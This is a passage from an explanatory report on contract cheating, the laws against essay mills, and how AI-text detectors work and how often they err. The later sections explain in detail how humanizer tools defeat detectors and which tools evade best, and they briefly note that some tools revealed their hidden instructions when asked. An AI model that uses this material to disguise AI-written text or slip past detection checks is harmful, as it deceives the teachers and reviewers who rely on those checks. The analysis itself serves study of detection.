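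England's legislators therefore left intent out of the offence. Selling is illegal if the work "could not reasonably be considered" to be the student's own. The seller has a defence if it proves that it did not know, and could not have found out with reasonable care, that the student would use the material or had to work alone. A disclaimer in the terms and conditions is not enough. But enforcement falls to the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, and England has no specialist body to investigate. The Advertising Standards Authority did act against misleading adverts, including one from a mill called BrilliantMinds in February 2023. It can stop an advert from appearing again, usually without a fine. The law also does not cover foreign mills, and it covers only work for students at English institutions.

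Australia has done the most. It gave its higher-education regulator, TEQSA, a yearly budget of A$660,000 for the work and the power to seek injunctions against foreign sites. The first injunction came in October 2021, against a mill probably in India, and required internet providers to block its site until 2026. Court orders turned out to be slow, and in 2022 TEQSA agreed a procedure with the main internet providers and blocked 40 sites without going to court. Together, those sites had been getting about half a million visits a month. TEQSA was watching about 600 sites, and a blocked firm can reopen at a new address.

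Ireland and Australia have also reported that many mills left or closed when the laws came in. In Austria, which passed a law in 2021, some German-language agencies began refusing customers with Austrian email addresses. Customers could get around this by opening another email account.

### Is a chatbot an essay mill?

Lawmakers wrote these offences broadly because essay mills pretend to be tutors. Gaumann and Veale argue that the broad wording may cover ChatGPT, at least in England and Australia.

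They argue that when a student gives a chatbot an essay question and hands in the answer, the chatbot has completed the assignment, and nobody could reasonably call the answer the student's own work. Since the English offence does not require intent, it makes no difference that the developer built the chatbot for other purposes. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty does not help the company either, because the Act rules out that kind of disclaimer as proof of innocence.

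The English offence covers only commercial services, but Gaumann and Veale argue that free chatbots can still count, because courts have long treated websites as businesses when they make money indirectly and free chatbots serve their owners' commercial strategies. Paid versions would count in any case. The offence also exempts generally available material, which protects textbooks and study guides. A developer could claim this exemption because anyone can use its chatbot, but the chatbot usually writes a different answer each time, so the essay itself is not generally available.

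The weak point in this argument is the defence of reasonable care. Gaumann and Veale describe the English offence as strict liability, but a developer could argue that it cannot tell a student's coursework from a practice question or a question asked out of curiosity. The developer would have to prove this, which would be harder if the student had pasted in the assignment brief with its word limit and marking criteria. No court has had to decide what reasonable care means for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Until one does, the argument shows only that a prosecution is possible in principle, not that it would succeed.

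Elsewhere the case against general chatbots is much weaker. Prosecutors in New Zealand would have to prove that the developer meant to give a student an unfair advantage. Ireland has an offence that doesn't require intent, but it seems to target people who sit exams for someone else. In Austria the seller must know, or be able to guess from the circumstances, that the student will submit the work. That is easier to guess from an order for a £250 essay than from a question to a nearly free chatbot.

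A second difficulty is that the same chatbot can supply an outline, some sources, a better opening paragraph, corrected grammar or the whole essay, so writing an essay and helping with one are no longer separate services. Maryland's law bans the sale of help with research if the seller knows that the buyer will hand in the paper more or less unchanged. New Zealand's covers only work that someone completes, provides or arranges for the student. The phrase "all or part" in England's law falls somewhere between the two, and could include a chapter, a paragraph or, on one reading, the research behind the work.

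It is unclear whether that wording covers humanizers. No English provision mentions tools for fooling detectors, but Gaumann and Veale argue that rewriting counts as completing part of the assignment, because a student who needs it is unlikely to be working independently. That reasoning fits a student disguising a chatbot's essay better than one who wrote her own and pays for rewording because she fears a false accusation, even though the tool does the same thing to both essays. If the offence depends on whether the student wrote the original text, the seller will usually not know whether it has committed one.

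Gaumann and Veale oppose prosecuting chatbot developers and propose a safe harbour, which would protect developers from essay-mill law if they took certain precautions. A developer could watermark its text. It could also help regulators identify which model an illegal mill was using and close the mill's account. Their most ambitious idea is for universities to send developers their exam questions in confidence. A developer could then keep any answers its model gave to those questions for a limited time and let universities compare them with students' work. Mills could avoid these measures by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own computers.

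### Laws against sellers, cheap essays for buyers

On this evidence, chatbots did more than the laws to shrink the market for essays written to order. The Kenyan writers who spoke to Context and People Daily blamed AI for their losses, and none of them mentioned a law. Their Facebook groups grew during the years when Australia, Ireland and England were passing their laws. US students are among their main customers, and sales to them flourished for decades after the first states banned the trade. Kenya had no law against ghostwriting when Citizen Digital reported on the practice.

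The buyer's calculation in the previous section suggests why. These laws punish the seller, so they don't change a student's penalty or her chance of being caught. At most they make a mill harder to find. Chatbots cut the price to almost nothing for every customer in every country and removed the risk of later blackmail by a ghostwriter. Of these factors, only the chance of being caught favoured human writers, and for a while it was enough to bring back customers like Harold.

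The strongest evidence that the laws worked comes from Australia, where TEQSA cut off half a million monthly visits to essay mills. But not every visit leads to a purchase, and some of those students presumably found another site. In England, Thomas Lancaster told the Guardian in 2025 that students were still using essay mills three years after the ban, though some had moved to chatbots. The ban and the move to chatbots both began in 2022, so a fall in English orders would not by itself show which one caused it.

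Paid human writing has shrunk, but some mills have changed what they sell. Sellers of AI essay apps should be easier to act against than a freelancer in Nairobi. An essay app depends on an app store, a payment company, an advertising platform and usually a model developer, and any of them can drop it. In many countries, a platform can become liable if it leaves up an illegal advert after being told about it. Universities could search the public advert archives and send such notices using little more than staff time, but Gaumann and Veale knew of nobody who was doing it.

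## How do AI detectors decide, and how often are they wrong?

Universities hoped that AI detectors would raise a student's chance of getting caught, which the laws could not do. The best current detectors almost never flag prose that a person wrote without help and catch nearly everything that a chatbot writes from scratch. They do much worse on short work, on text from models newer than their training data, and on essays that a student drafted and a chatbot improved.

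### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one, usually one of the most probable. Its output therefore consists largely of tokens that a similar model would have predicted, and statistical detectors look for this pattern. Researchers also call them zero-shot detectors because they don't need training on examples of human and AI writing.

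The simplest statistic is perplexity. The detector runs the text through a language model, records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and combines the n results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p)

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The phrase's perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. A phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would rate the first phrase as more likely to be AI-written.

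Treating predictable text as AI-written and surprising text as human causes errors in both directions. People write predictable prose when they define a standard concept or describe a routine method, and a chatbot writes surprising prose in response to a strange question. Later detectors therefore compare a text's probability with a baseline for that text.

DetectGPT, from 2023, gets its baseline by altering the text. A second model replaces some of the phrases, many times over, and the detector calculates

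d = log p(text) − average log p(altered versions)

If a language model wrote the text, the wording is already close to the most probable, so almost every change lowers its probability and d is large. Changes to a person's wording raise the probability about as often as they lower it, so d stays near zero. This measure is called "probability curvature" because AI text sits at the top of a sharp peak in probability. Scoring all the altered versions is slow, so Fast-DetectGPT uses a single pass to compare the probability of each actual token with the average probability expected if the model had chosen the token itself.

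Binoculars, from 2024, uses two language models. It divides the log of a text's perplexity by the log of its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's token choices would be, on average, under the other. Suppose a student and a chatbot each write an essay on an obscure medieval tax, and both essays have a log perplexity of 3.0. If the log cross-perplexity is 2.7 for the student's essay and 3.4 for the chatbot's, the ratios are 1.11 and 0.88. The lower ratio suggests AI because that essay is more predictable than its subject would suggest.

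All these methods have to estimate probabilities with a stand-in model, because the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not let outsiders run their models. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors that use stand-ins on peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. They set each threshold so that it flagged no human reviews in a calibration set. Fast-DetectGPT caught every review that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written from the paper alone. On reviews from a newer group of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught about 70%, and Binoculars' rate fell from 51% to 22%. The newer set also used more varied prompts, so the change of models may not explain the whole drop.

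The researchers then gave Fast-DetectGPT the paper under review to use when calculating probabilities, much as a lecturer might supply the essay question. It caught 3 to 6 percentage points more of the new models' reviews, but also wrongly flagged twice as many reviews that a person had written and a model had polished.

### Learning from pairs

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects a large number of human texts and has language models write a matching text for each one, on the same subject and of similar length. The developer then trains a neural network to score every text from 0 to 1, with AI texts near 1 and human texts near 0. The matching matters because a network trained on news stories by people and poems by chatbots might learn only to tell news from poetry. The developer doesn't choose which features the network uses, so nobody can say exactly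 why it flagged a given essay.

Pangram and GPTZero both work this way. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram splits a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall label. Recent versions of both can also label a text as a mix of human and AI writing.

Classifiers go out of date when the models change. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human-written passages as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers on peer reviews, and these failed on reviews from any model left out of the training data. Vendors have to keep retraining their products, while students can use a new model on the day it comes out.

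### What the number means

A detector's score is calculated on a scale that differs between products and even between kinds of writing, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90 out of 100 students with that score cheated. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for the detector OriginalityAI was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. The detector almost always scored novel excerpts by Claude Opus 4 higher than human ones (AUROC 0.9999), but the average difference was only 0.42. A user who assumed that 0.5 meant even odds would have missed many AI-written texts that the detector had correctly ranked above human ones.

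Even a better scale would not establish misconduct. The teaching centre at the University of Kentucky (2026) points out that a score cannot show whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph or only tidied up a student's draft. Some courses may ban both uses, while others may allow the second.

### Tests on unaltered text

Jabarian and Imas ran the most favourable of the large independent tests. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of customer review. They then had four language models write a counterpart to each passage. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5, and the range in the last column runs from the easiest model to the hardest.

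| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Open-source classifier | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, but its true false positive rate on such texts could still be as high as about 0.15%. The corpus has no student essays, and half of it is excerpts from novels published before 2000, which are very different from coursework. The human-written passages also came from public datasets, so the vendors may have trained their detectors on some of them. Saha and colleagues raise the same worry about their own human-written reviews.

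Evidence from scientific abstracts also supports the low false positive rate, at least for Pangram. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. But it also labeled many abstracts "fully human" after a language model had rewritten them. The share it missed ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and depended heavily on the model and version used.

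The gap between missing 2% and missing 45% comes partly from the text the model was given. In the Notre Dame experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram missed under 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the full article, but between 20% and 36% of those it rewrote from the existing abstract. A rewritten abstract keeps some of the author's choices, so it contains fewer of the model's choices for the detector to find.

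The largest test on students' work had much less reassuring results. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting AI to detect AI?*, ran 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and program code. The detectors performed acceptably on theses but failed systematically on short coursework and on code. Jabarian and Imas got their good results from three leading products, so a university's choice of detector may matter as much as its decision to use one.

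Short texts are harder to classify because a statistical detector averages over tokens, and the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The score for a 900-word essay therefore has about a third as much noise as the score for a 100-word answer. Trained classifiers have a similar problem. With thresholds tuned to each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and none of the résumés, which averaged nearly 800.

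The effect of academic subject is less clear. Sun and colleagues found a bias against science and engineering students, whose technical prose is formulaic. Karr and colleagues found the reverse in published abstracts. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. It flagged none from 2013 to 2015 in any subject, so theologians may have been using chatbots more than chemists did. Scores also rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which would put some disciplines at a disadvantage regardless of who wrote the text.

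The chance that a detector wrongly flags a student at least once rises with the number of pieces she submits. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates per applicant, because each applicant wrote several essays. At a rate of 1% per essay, a student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly while most students never are. To a misconduct panel, her repeated flags would look like a pattern of cheating.

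### Essays that are partly AI

The peer-review data are the best evidence on mixed writing. Several scientific conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish their prose but not to supply the content, and many university courses have the same rule. To imitate this kind of polishing, Saha and colleagues took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the meaning. They discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original.

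On the harder set, Pangram labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed that the models had added no new technical content, so the labels were mistakes. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by the open-weight model Qwen. If every reviewer at a conference with 75,000 reviews used a model only for polishing, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

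The "mixed" label does not solve the problem, because the two detectors use it so differently. Pangram called about three-quarters of the polished reviews human, while GPTZero called about 86% of them mixed. If a university punished only "AI" labels, it would wrongly accuse about 3% of the students who had polished their work. If it banned all AI help and punished "mixed" labels as well, Pangram would miss most offenders and GPTZero would catch nearly all. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

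When a model expanded a reviewer's own key points into a full review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and 5.8% "mixed". Lecturers would disagree about whether students who have a model write up their own points this way are cheating.

Pangram flagged 64% of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts that Karr and colleagues had lightly rewritten with AI, far more than the 3% Saha and colleagues found. Karr and colleagues' prompt invited more than a grammar check, whereas Saha and colleagues told the models to leave the content alone. Karr and colleagues also counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag, while the 3% covers only texts labelled wholly "AI". A student who types "improve this" probably gets something closer to Karr and colleagues' rewrites. When Saha and colleagues' prompt did not tell the model to preserve the content, it often added some, and Pangram flagged more of the results.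 Edits in the style of the grammar checker Grammarly did not raise the rate much.

Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested detectors on over 900 student essays and more than 12,500 AI essays with different amounts of human contribution, and most detectors struggled with essays in the middle of that range. The researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). The results suggest that Turnitin may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use, which would make a student who cheated look more like one who barely used a chatbot.

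### Students who learned English later

The best-known figure on detector errors comes from Weixin Liang and colleagues' 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL English test. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity, because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes the next word easier to predict. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

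That was a sound warning about the detectors of early 2023, but people still quote it as if it described today's. Goldbach repeated the 61% in November 2026 without saying that the test was three years old. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, discussed the finding more carefully that August. It also cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives, and concludes that no universal accuracy figure exists. HEPI still thinks the false-positive rate is worst for students who learned English later.

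Newer tests have not settled whether that is true of current products. *False Positives in AI Writing Detection* (2026) tested two detectors, ZeroGPT and Copyleaks, on ten essays by Filipino students, which is far too few to estimate an error rate. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Karr and colleagues compared native and non-native writers. The Notre Dame data weakly suggest that the mechanism has changed. Plain vocabulary raised the risk in 2023, but in 2026 higher scores went with longer and more academic words. That analysis mixed human abstracts with AI rewrites, so it cannot show what happens to unaided writing.

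If the hint is right, a student who writes simple English without help may now be fairly safe from being wrongly flagged, while one who uses a chatbot to translate or polish her own ideas is not. Saha and colleagues' reviews support the second point, since those translated by a model were wrongly labelled "AI" about as often as the polished ones. Students working in a second language have the most reason to seek such help, so a detector could flag them more often even if it treated all unaided text equally.

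### A thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, a chatbot wrote 100 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 9 of the 99 flagged students, or 9%, are innocent. With a rate of 5% it flags 45 human essays, and 45 of 135, a third, are innocent. If b is the share of essays that are AI, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

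share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bd)

When fewer students use AI, a larger share of the accusations are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 10 human-written ones, even with a 1% false positive rate, so more than a third of the accused students would be innocent.

Tests of Pangram on untouched text support a false positive rate now much lower than 1%, as a vendor could point out. But suppose 300 of the 900 honest students had a chatbot polish their grammar, as their course allowed. At Pangram's 3.1% rate for polished text, about 9 of them would be labeled "AI", as many as the 1% detector flagged among all 900. A university buys a detector to learn how its students use AI, but it needs to know that already to work out its own error rate.

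### Switching the detector off

Universities have been giving up on detectors for several reasons, including inaccuracy. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. It relies partly on Weber-Wulff and colleagues' *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), which Jabarian and Imas dismiss as out of date. In South Africa, the University of the Free State gave similar reasons when it decided to end AI detection in every faculty, according to Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a Boise State University committee found too little value to justify adopting detectors or using their output as evidence.

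Other universities dropped Turnitin products over the use of students' work. Arcadia University (2026) let its contract for Turnitin's AI detection lapse because the new terms gave the company a permanent licence to use student papers to develop its products, including AI. Southampton dropped Turnitin over the same issue, as Luckhurst reports in *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*. The University of New England in Australia switched off Turnitin's AI indicator in February 2026 because it had redesigned its assessments and no longer needed the indicator. Students there may now use AI freely in some tasks and do the rest under controlled conditions.

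Washington State University (2026) cancelled its subscription the same month. It told instructors in a memo that human experts who use AI regularly recognise AI text better than novices but can still wrongly flag 4% or more of human writing, a higher rate than Turnitin's. The provost's office concluded that suspicion alone is not enough for a finding against a student either. The cancellation took effect mid-semester, and the university's Faculty Senate complained about the short notice in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

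The move away from AI detectors seems broad. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes it happening across the United States, and Turnitin's own survey of educators, covered in IT Brief UK's *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* (2026), found institutions moving away from detection alone. The survey's finding is more credible because it goes against Turnitin's interest in selling detection.

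One argument for keeping detectors is that lecturers without them still form suspicions, which may be less accurate than the software and harder for a student to challenge. In the Deakin experiments on bought essays, markers wrongly suspected 13% to 17% of genuine assignments. Detectors may also deter students, who seem to overweight small risks, even if the software catches few of them. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions choose the highest false positive rate they can tolerate, set the threshold to meet it, and accept however many AI essays get through. They recommend a strict cap in education so that students can use grammar tools safely. Pangram met a cap of 0.5% and still caught nearly all the AI passages.

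Karr and colleagues, who are much more sceptical, would still allow a score as one input alongside drafts, the student's disclosed use of AI and her explanation of the work. But people do not weigh a percentage like other evidence. The University of Kentucky warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. A marker who has seen "92% AI" will probably read the student's explanation less generously. Agreement from a second detector is weaker corroboration than it looks, since both may react to the same features of a student's style. One safeguard would be to have someone assess the other evidence before seeing the score.

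A cap also means little unless a university measures the error rate on its own students' writing. The admissions researchers did this by running the detectors on essays written before ChatGPT, and many universities must have thousands of old essays they could use. But they would need permission to upload them, and the contract terms that drove Arcadia and Southampton away would make it hard to get.

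## What do humanizers do to a text, and do they beat the detectors?

The error rates in the previous section are for text that nobody had tried to disguise. Students who fear a detector can pay for a humanizer, but test results conflict on how well humanizers work. In a test at Notre Dame, Undetectable AI got at least 96% of AI rewrites past Pangram and GPTZero, yet a tool of the same name came last in the October 2026 league table.

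### Who sells humanizers, and to whom

Nobody seems to have a full count of these tools. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) audits 19 humanizers and paraphrasers chosen for search popularity and academic relevance. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 commercial ones. Undetectable AI alone advertised more than 22 million users in March 2026, though that figure may include people who tried it once and never paid. In early 2025, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, passed text to outside humanizers, so students could generate an essay and disguise it in the same window.

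Much of the advertising runs on social media. The New York Times story in The Star describes a TikTok video by Carter Smith, an influencer with 6.5 million followers, in which an app called Grubby AI makes a ChatGPT essay look as if a person wrote it. The video was not labeled as an ad, although Smith had earlier said he was a paid partner of the app. Established companies are more discreet. Microsoft's *How to use AI detectors and humanizer tools* presents humanizing as ordinary editing for tone and readability, and Grammarly will find and replace phrases that might set off a detector.

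Undetectable AI and Phrasly both offer a refund if a detector flags the rewritten text as not human. The refund covers only the price of that rewrite, even if the student has to repeat the year.

Other firms besides Quillbot offer both checking and rewriting. Scribbr offers its *AI Humanizer* on the same website as its plagiarism checker and AI detector, and Undetectable AI has its own detector, which it advertises as more than 99% accurate. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, describe a trade in checking AI-detection scores for anxious students. Some universities set a score above which disciplinary action may follow, so those students know what score they need to stay under.

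Some detectors appear to be fake. *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026) describes tests by AFP's fact-checkers of three of them, JustDone, TextGuard and Refinely. The sites rated every sample of human writing in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English as largely AI, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic. The sites also flagged nonsense as AI. JustDone rated a news report about the US-Iran war 88% AI and offered to humanize it for up to US$9.99. JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests their verdicts were scripted. JustDone told AFP that its free version uses a lighter model and may be less precise.

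Besides the humanizers sold to students, Masrour and colleagues found some aimed at marketers who publish hundreds of AI blog posts and worry that search engines will demote them. In *The AI Detection False Economy*, Betts (2026) reports writing an article for the marketing industry without any AI. Leading detectors rated it 100%, 78% and 42% AI, and some others required payment before showing a result.

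*“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a humanizer that Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, built for research papers and grant applications. Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, supports such tools because they help researchers who write in a second language. Michael Lauer, who oversaw grants at the US National Institutes of Health, considers using one to get around a detector very serious misconduct. Ding replied that the fault lies with authors who hide their use of AI. He also changed the tool's description from removing common traces of AI to improving clarity and tone.

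### What rewriting changes

Some humanizers swap words and phrases for synonyms and leave the sentence structure alone. Others have a language model rewrite the text to sound more like a person, and these tend to stray further from the original. Masrour and colleagues could tell that some tools use a language model because a few revealed their hidden instructions when asked.

Undetectable AI is proprietary, so Karr and colleagues compared 2,568 texts before and after it had rewritten them.

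| Average per text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ten or more characters | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Words on the Academic Word List | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Different words as a share of all words | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| Length in words | 180 | 229 |
| Words per sentence | 23.6 | 28.4 |

After rewriting, the texts were plainer, longer and more repetitive. Some of the extra repetition comes from the length, because longer texts reuse more words. In the recent example with the largest drop in score, a political science abstract grew from 129 words to 311, and its average sentence from 26 words to 62. The share of words from the Academic Word List, which contains 570 words common in scholarly prose, such as "analyse", fell from 25% to under 1%. Pangram and GPTZero both scored the first version 1 and the second 0.

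Trained classifiers such as Pangram and GPTZero had given higher scores to abstracts with more long and academic words, and Undetectable AI removes such words. Abstracts that lost more of them tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlations were loose, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so other changes probably matter too.

Statistical detectors fail for a simpler reason, which is that they score improbable wording as more human, and an unexpected synonym is less probable than the word the model chose. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.63 when Bao and colleagues tested it on text altered by commercial tools, human editors and language models.

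Humanizing a text can make it easier for one detector to catch and harder for another. Wang and colleagues ran AI-styled versions of US government texts through a humanizer that anyone can download. The AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.54 to 0.65, while that of a classifier called RADAR fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The AI drafts were deliberately stilted, and Binoculars could barely tell them from human writing before they were humanized.

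Commercial tools hid AI text better than human editors did. Bao and colleagues paid five editors about $2,000 ($8 a text) to rework 250 AI texts, and the editors changed more than half of each. Having three commercial tools rewrite 765 texts cost about $500 (65 cents a text). Fast-DetectGPT still identified the hand-edited texts with high accuracy but often failed on the tools' output. The editors were asked to vary words, syntax and order but not to evade a detector, and a writer who checks each draft against one might do better. Still, students who pay a Kenyan writer extra to repair a chatbot's essay may be getting less protection than a cheap subscription to one of these tools would give them.

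### The Notre Dame test

Karr and colleagues sampled 800 English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and kept the 642 that were a suitable length and came with the full article. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite with the article for reference, and a new abstract written from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored the original and the three new versions, Undetectable AI rewrote all four, and the detectors scored them again. The table shows the share of texts that each detector scored at 0.5 or higher. "Light edits" are the rewrites based on the abstract alone, which also count among "all AI rewrites".

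| Texts | Pangram before | Pangram after | GPTZero before | GPTZero after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Light edits, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 3.3% | 37.6% | 3.3% |
| Light edits, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 3.6% | 48.5% | 3.9% |
| All AI rewrites, 2013–15 | 80.6% | 1.5% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| All AI rewrites, 2023–25 | 86.5% | 3.4% | 61.6% | 3.9% |

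After humanizing, the detectors did worst on the text they had caught most easily before. Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote for 2013–15 papers from the article alone, but none of them after humanizing. Gemini had already been told to write naturally, so asking a chatbot to sound human did far less to avoid detection than using the dedicated tool.

Checking the texts with a second detector would not have helped. Pangram and GPTZero ranked them fairly similarly before humanizing, with a correlation of about 0.7, but afterwards the correlation fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers also had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge the texts. It still flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized rewrites, but it also flagged 47% of the abstracts that people had written before chatbots existed, so it would be too unreliable to use in a misconduct case.

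The study used one rewriting model, one humanizer at one setting and two detectors. The abstracts averaged 180 words, below Turnitin's 300-word minimum, and a full essay would give a detector much more text to analyze. Karr and colleagues also measured the vocabulary and sentence length of the humanized abstracts but did not check whether they still described the research correctly, so an abstract that passed every detector could still be inaccurate.

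### The same tool in last place

Wang and colleagues analysed an October 2026 league table that scored 11 humanizers by the average probability, across seven detectors, that a person had written the text. Scores ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI to 0.96 for WriteHuman, and nine of the 11 tools scored at least 0.60. On this evidence most humanizers work fairly well, but the one that did best at Notre Dame hardly works.

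Averaging could hide a success against one detector. A tool that always fooled one of the seven and never fooled the others would average 0.14. But Undetectable AI fooled two detectors at Notre Dame. If both were among the seven and it still fooled them 96% of the time, its average could not be below 0.27. So either the league table did not include both detectors or the two tests differed in some other way.

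The date is a plausible reason. Karr and colleagues presented their results in late August, after collecting vendors' claims between December 2025 and May 2026, so they probably ran their tests some months before the October cycle. In July, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said the company was working on an upgrade designed to detect humanizers, according to 李. A detector company would probably start with the output of the most popular tools, since customers submit it most often. If so, Undetectable AI may have done badly in October because it had so many users.

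The settings and texts differed too. Karr and colleagues used version 11 with the options "Balanced", "Doctorate" and "Article", which may suit abstracts better than the league table's application essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails and news. The league table's texts came from six AI models, while the Notre Dame rewrites came from one. The league table has only 33 texts, but a tool that nearly always passes would be very unlikely to average 0.13 on them by chance. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same version of the tool on both sets of texts on the same day.

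An evasion rate therefore describes one tool against one detector at one time. A teacher who tried several humanizers for Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* found that they fooled detectors only some of the time. Students face more uncertainty than the researchers, because they usually cannot see the score their university's detector will give. But a student who reads the league table will buy WriteHuman, so the best tool matters more to a university than the average one.

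### Numbers, names and quotations

Wang and colleagues also measured what rewriting did to checkable details. Their program listed every number, date, personal name, organization and quoted passage in the source and looked for each in the rewrite. Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such detail, and the tools changed or lost something in 35% to 65% of those 20. In the September cycle, which used different sources, the range was 19% to 50%.

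Quotations account for much of the damage. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word. Only six of those passages were statements by named people, though. Most of the others were sample phrases, such as suggested wording for asking a manager for a promotion, which can be reworded without harm. When only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of the relevant documents.

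The program flags some changes wrongly and misses others. A second AI system checked a sample of the results and agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations that the program had flagged. The program also missed a rewrite that cut the rest before an event from two or three days to one, because it mistook "second" in "a second ride" for the number two.

WriteHuman, the best evader, was also among the most destructive, changing or losing 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names. HIX Bypass scored 0.77 for evasion and altered 3 numbers and no names. Across the 11 tools, those that evaded detection better tended to keep a smaller share of details (correlation −0.46), but the uncertainty range includes zero. A careful buyer may be able to find a tool that both passes a detector and keeps the facts.

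Masrour and colleagues read samples of the humanized text and sorted the tools into three tiers by the quality of the prose. The worst tools added invented citations, rows of question marks or stray fragments of computer code. Undetectable AI was in the bottom tier because of typos and prose at the level of an elementary school pupil. When GPT-4o was asked to choose the more fluent text, it preferred the humanized version 26% of the time for top-tier tools and 3% for the bottom tier. A language model may favour prose like its own, and the three researchers work for Pangram, which sells a detector that humanizers are meant to evade. The teacher at Tech & Learning thought humanizing tended to improve the writing, although it often still read as AI.

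For someone buying an essay, a humanizer reduces the chance of being caught, but it also lowers the mark by introducing wrong dates and clumsy sentences. Altered quotations could also help a marker, who can check them against their sources. Honest students misquote too, so one altered quotation would not prove cheating, but it would be a good reason to ask the student about the source.

### Training on humanized text

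Detector companies have responded by retraining their models on humanized text. Masrour and colleagues bought a basic monthly subscription to each humanizer and ran both human and AI texts through it. They added the results to the training data with their original labels, so an essay by a person still counted as human after humanizing. They wanted the network to ignore the marks of a humanizer rather than treat them as signs of AI. Humanized text made up less than 1% of the data, so they trained the network on each humanized example 18 times.

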